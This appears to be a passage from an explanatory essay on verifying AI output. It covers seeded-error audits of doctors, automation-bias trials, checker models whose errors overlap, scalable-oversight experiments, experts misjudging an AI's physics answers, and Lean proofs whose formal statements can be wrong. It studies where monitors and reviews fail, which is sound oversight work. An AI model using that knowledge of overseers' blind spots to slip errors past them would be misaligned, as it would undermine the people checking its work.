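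- To test whether a new routine raises detection from 50% to 80%, a clinic would need about 40 seeded errors under the old routine and 40 under the new one, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.
- To detect an improvement from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 under each.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the errors are similar in difficulty and that catching one doesn't make a doctor more alert to the next. Twenty errors are also too few to rank doctors, because the measured rate for a doctor who catches 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. If a clinic sent out monthly peer comparisons, they would mostly reflect chance.

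A doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day, 1% of them seeded with errors, would see 20 seeded errors in about two months. If the seeded drafts were added to the doctor's usual load and each took five minutes to review, they would add an average of about two and a half minutes a day. The clinic would also need to audit some of the correct drafts to measure false rejections.

### The risk of inserting errors in live care

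Unlike a fake bomb that an officer misses, a fake dose can harm a patient if the doctor approves it and the software fails to withdraw it. The clinic therefore needs a safeguard that holds every seeded draft after approval, tells the doctor about the error and restores the correct version. Even then, the doctor may already have told the patient the wrong dose, or may remember a false laboratory result at the next visit.

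Suppose 50 doctors each review 50 drafts a day for 250 days a year, and the clinic seeds errors in 1% of the drafts, or 6,250 a year. If the doctors miss half of these and the safeguard that removes missed errors fails once in 1,000 times, about three seeded errors will reach patients each year. If 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, the doctors will also see about 12,500 real errors a year, and raising their detection rate by one percentage point would stop 125 more of them. By this count, even a slight improvement would justify the program, provided the seeded errors were no more dangerous than the real ones. However, a patient injured by a seeded error would have good reason to ask why the clinic took the risk.

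The clinic can avoid most of that risk by using closed cases or invented patients. This works best where reviewers don't know the patients, as with radiologists reading scans from several hospitals or medical directors reviewing insurance claims. A family doctor would notice an unfamiliar name and might check that draft with unusual care. For family doctors, the clinic could instead plant only low-risk errors in drafts for their own patients, such as an unnecessary repeat blood test, but catching those wouldn't prove that the doctors would catch a dangerous dose.

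## Trials and cases that give the reviewer an independent way to check

Answering first, writing justifications and hunting for seeded errors all depend on what the reviewer already knows. A family doctor who never learned that poor kidney function limits a drug's dose needs an independent check, such as a second AI model, a laboratory test or a program that checks doses. The check is useful only if it tends to be right when the AI is wrong.

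### A warning light from three models

Qazi and colleagues found that 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from a chatbot's errors, and then tested a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

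One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light with a numerical rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three AI models.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, scores on those were about 15 points higher. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may have offset about half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free advice. The doctors also saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came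 from the light.

According to the trial's registration, the light turned red when the three models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only when the average was 100%, and orange in between. An average can hide one model's low confidence. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, two models at 100% and one at 45% would average about 82%, and the doctor would see orange. A light based on the lowest score would turn red, but it would also raise more false alarms.

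The registration lists the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so it was rating its own output. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for GPT-5.1 to miss them. GPT-5.1 is more likely to miss mistakes it makes on its own, and the other two models may miss them too.

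### Why the models' errors have to differ

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 treatment plans, and 100 of them contain a wrong dose. A second model judges whether each dose is right, and the doctor sees a warning when it objects. The second model also makes 100 mistakes, either by accepting a wrong dose or by objecting to a right one. How much it helps depends on where those mistakes fall:

| | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared | Errors fully shared |
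|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans with a warning | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong plans without a warning | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Right plans with a warning | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Second model's scrutiny score | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |

The second model is 90% accurate in every column, so its accuracy alone does not show whether it is useful as a checker. In the last column it is a checkpoint in name only, and it is harmful if the doctor takes the lack of a warning as reassurance.

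The doctor would find it hard to notice the problem from the warnings. Half the warnings are justified in both the first and second columns, so a doctor who checked every warning would get the same impression of the system's quality in either case. The columns differ in the plans without warnings, which a busy doctor is least likely to open. A hospital can measure how much the models' errors overlap by running both models on cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

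Adding more models solves the problem only if they fail on different cases. If a third and a fourth model also accept the 60 wrong doses in the middle column, those plans still reach the doctor without a warning. Models may well fail together, since developers train them on much of the same text. They can also receive the same incomplete information. If none of them receives the kidney test result, all of them may approve the dose, whereas a simple program that reads the laboratory database could flag it.

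A warning is also less likely to be justified when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 plans were wrong, a second model with unrelated errors would flag 18 of the 20 wrong plans and 98 of the 980 right ones. Only about one in six warnings would be justified, and doctors might start to dismiss the warnings, as they do medication alerts.

### Help from the AI under review

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI on work that the supervisor cannot fully judge. Many of the proposed methods use AI to help the supervisor, for example by having a model criticize its own answer or debate a copy of itself.

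*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of help. Participants judged answers to two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. For each question, they answered on their own, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

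In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without any AI.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Before any help | 55% |
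| After questioning the chatbot | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the chatbot | 73% |
| **Second study** | |
| Online research without AI | 73% |
| AI's answer, then online research | 74% |
| AI's answer and its list of things to look up, then online research | 73% |
| **AI alone, in both studies** | 75% |

No group scored higher than the AI's 75%. A participant who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have done at least as well as the average participant, and would have saved 20 minutes per question in the second study.

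When the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were more likely to get the question right. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the AI's answer was right. However, they had not planned this comparison in advance, and the overall difference between 69% and 73% was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments probably helped because an argument for the other answer contains material that the AI's own explanation leaves out.

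The first study's figures also give a rough scrutiny score. Each person faced one question on which the AI's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got it right, a detection rate of 0.38. The averages imply that people got about 82% of the other questions right, so the score is about 0.20. This slightly overstates how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40 of the 72, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

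The list of things to look up did not raise accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, those who received a list did slightly worse than those who did not. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the items were likely to give a layperson a useful lead.

People became more confident in the AI's answer after 20 minutes of online research, even when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may feel that they have confirmed the conclusion. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their accuracy was still about 75%.

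The ten people who worked without AI averaged about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, whether they would have done better or worse alone, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

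People who have not seen the AI's answer could therefore be a more useful check on it. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, an answer that both reached separately would be right about 89% of the time. When they disagreed, each would be about equally likely to be right, but an organization would know which cases to send to an expert.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a model did better than either the model alone or people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people who talked to the model for longer did worse on factual questions. Participants may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works as long as people know things the model does not, which is becoming less common.

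Experiments on debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge, have also had good results. But they compared debate with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real systems are right much more often, so it is harder to improve on deferring to them. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had helped human judges do better than they would by consulting a modern model that gave its own preferred answer.

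### When the expert is wrong

These participants were not experts. Specialists who have already worked out the answer should be much better at judging an AI's work, but they can be wrong too.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems, each with a solution that nobody could look up or guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved them for less than $3 each on average.

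The researchers initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50. No other agent solved the problem it missed.

In the first round of marking, reviewers wrongly rejected a series of answers, even though they had chosen the problems themselves, were working in their own specialty, and had little time pressure. The researchers found these errors because they treated a disagreement as a reason to check both answers. If a hospital compares AI drafts with one specialist's opinion and counts every difference against the AI, it will record the specialist's mistakes as the AI's. It would do better to show both versions to a second specialist without saying which is which.

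Disagreements reveal only the errors that the expert and the AI do not share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so they could have made the same mistakes as the AI. But the answers were numbers that were hard to guess, and two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same number. A match is therefore strong evidence that both answers are right. A match is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, where any two wrong answers are the same.

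The results also illustrate that a checker less capable than the system it checks, whether a model or a person, mostly produces false alarms. Chandra and colleagues tested four other agents, and Astra solved every problem that any of them solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. If GLM had served as Astra's checker, it would have failed to confirm 28 right answers and could have exposed at most one wrong one. Opus would have failed to confirm three right answers, and it too could have exposed at most one wrong one.

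### Software that checks every step

In mathematics, a program can check a proof without being able to write it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, with the proof broken into small steps. The program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check does not require understanding why the proof works or trusting whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine closely.

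A machine-checked proof largely escapes the verification dilemma, because checking it takes the expert almost no effort however hard it was to find. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that an AI had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain yes-or-no problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had posed it with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it.

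Of the two reasons, the one based on Lean is more independent of AI. Some of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), explained the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* and mention that they used Anthropic's public models while working on it. An unreleased Anthropic model had helped to find the proof, so the public models might conceivably share a blind spot with it. Lean would reject an invalid step no matter how many models found it convincing.

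Human reading alone would also be too slow for what AI now produces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), only some had Lean certificates, and almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. If the formal statement of a certified result is correct, mathematicians can rely on the result right away and work out the ideas later. Before relying on an uncertified result, they have to read the proof or wait for a certificate.

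Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). A person reading one line per second without stopping would need almost six years to read them all.

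### What the expert still has to check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not check whether the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts a list correctly, and writes a formal statement requiring only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

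For a famous theorem, checking the statement and the definitions it uses can be fairly little work, and an expert can concentrate on that. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in ordinary notation, while the machine-checked proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) has 13 million lines. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the people best qualified to check the statement and definitions include the two who posed it, even if they cannot follow the proof.

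Software is harder to check because people rarely agree on a complete description of what a program should do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries show only that 239 test programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks, assuming inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. These guarantees are valuable for security, but a library that calculates drug doses could have all of them and still return the wrong dose.

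Several people who work on verification have made the same point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their argument does not depend on that. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to describe quite different guarantees.

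Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its own systems. A mistake in the material that the checker accepts without checking had made one theorem weaker than intended, and a proof of that weaker theorem would have passed. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool that made the formal statements easier to review.

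Even with a machine-checked proof, a person therefore still has to check the theorem, though that means reading one page instead of millions of lines. Like any other human review, this check can become a formality if reviewers see that the proof passed and sign off without reading the theorem. An organization could test for this by occasionally weakening a theorem, for instance by deleting the requirement that the sorted list keep its items, and seeing whether reviewers notice.

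### What medicine has instead

No program can confirm that a treatment plan is right for a patient, because nobody can write down in advance everything that would make it right. Software can check narrow rules, such as the highest dose for a given level of kidney function. Medication alerts already do this, but most of the alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed were irrelevant to the patient. The software had applied its rules, but the rules did not capture what a doctor would want to know. The same problem arises in mathematics when the formal statement is wrong, but it is much worse in medicine.

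For the rest, doctors have to rely on tests, records and what happens to the patient. A laboratory test is a good check because its errors come from chemistry and biology and so have little reason to coincide with a language model's. Suppose an AI diagnoses the same disease in 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. A blood test for the disease is positive in 90% of people who have it and 5% of those who do not. The test results would contradict 95 of the 100 wrong diagnoses and 90 of the 900 right ones.

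That is a scrutiny score of 0.85, better than any group of doctors achieved in the experiments with wrong AI advice. But it takes 1,000 tests, and when the test contradicts the AI, the AI is right almost half the time, so the doctor still has to work out which is correct. The test also adds nothing if the AI already used its result to reach the diagnosis.

The patient's record is easier to consult, as long as the doctor looks at the original entries. In the arthritis case, software could display the kidney result beside the proposed dose. An AI-written summary is a poor substitute because, if the AI overlooked the kidney test when it wrote the plan, it may have left the test out of the summary too, and the doctor would see no discrepancy between the two.

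Outcomes are the most independent check, but they usually arrive too late to stop the error. They are also hard to interpret for a single patient, since many people recover despite the wrong treatment and some get worse despite the right one. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw the results of 60 patients and still believed an AI's meaningless labels. Outcomes work better when someone collects them for thousands of patients and compares groups, as the Swedish mammography trial did with cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital can use such comparisons to learn whether its reviewers are catching errors, but they won't help a doctor decide on one patient's plan today.
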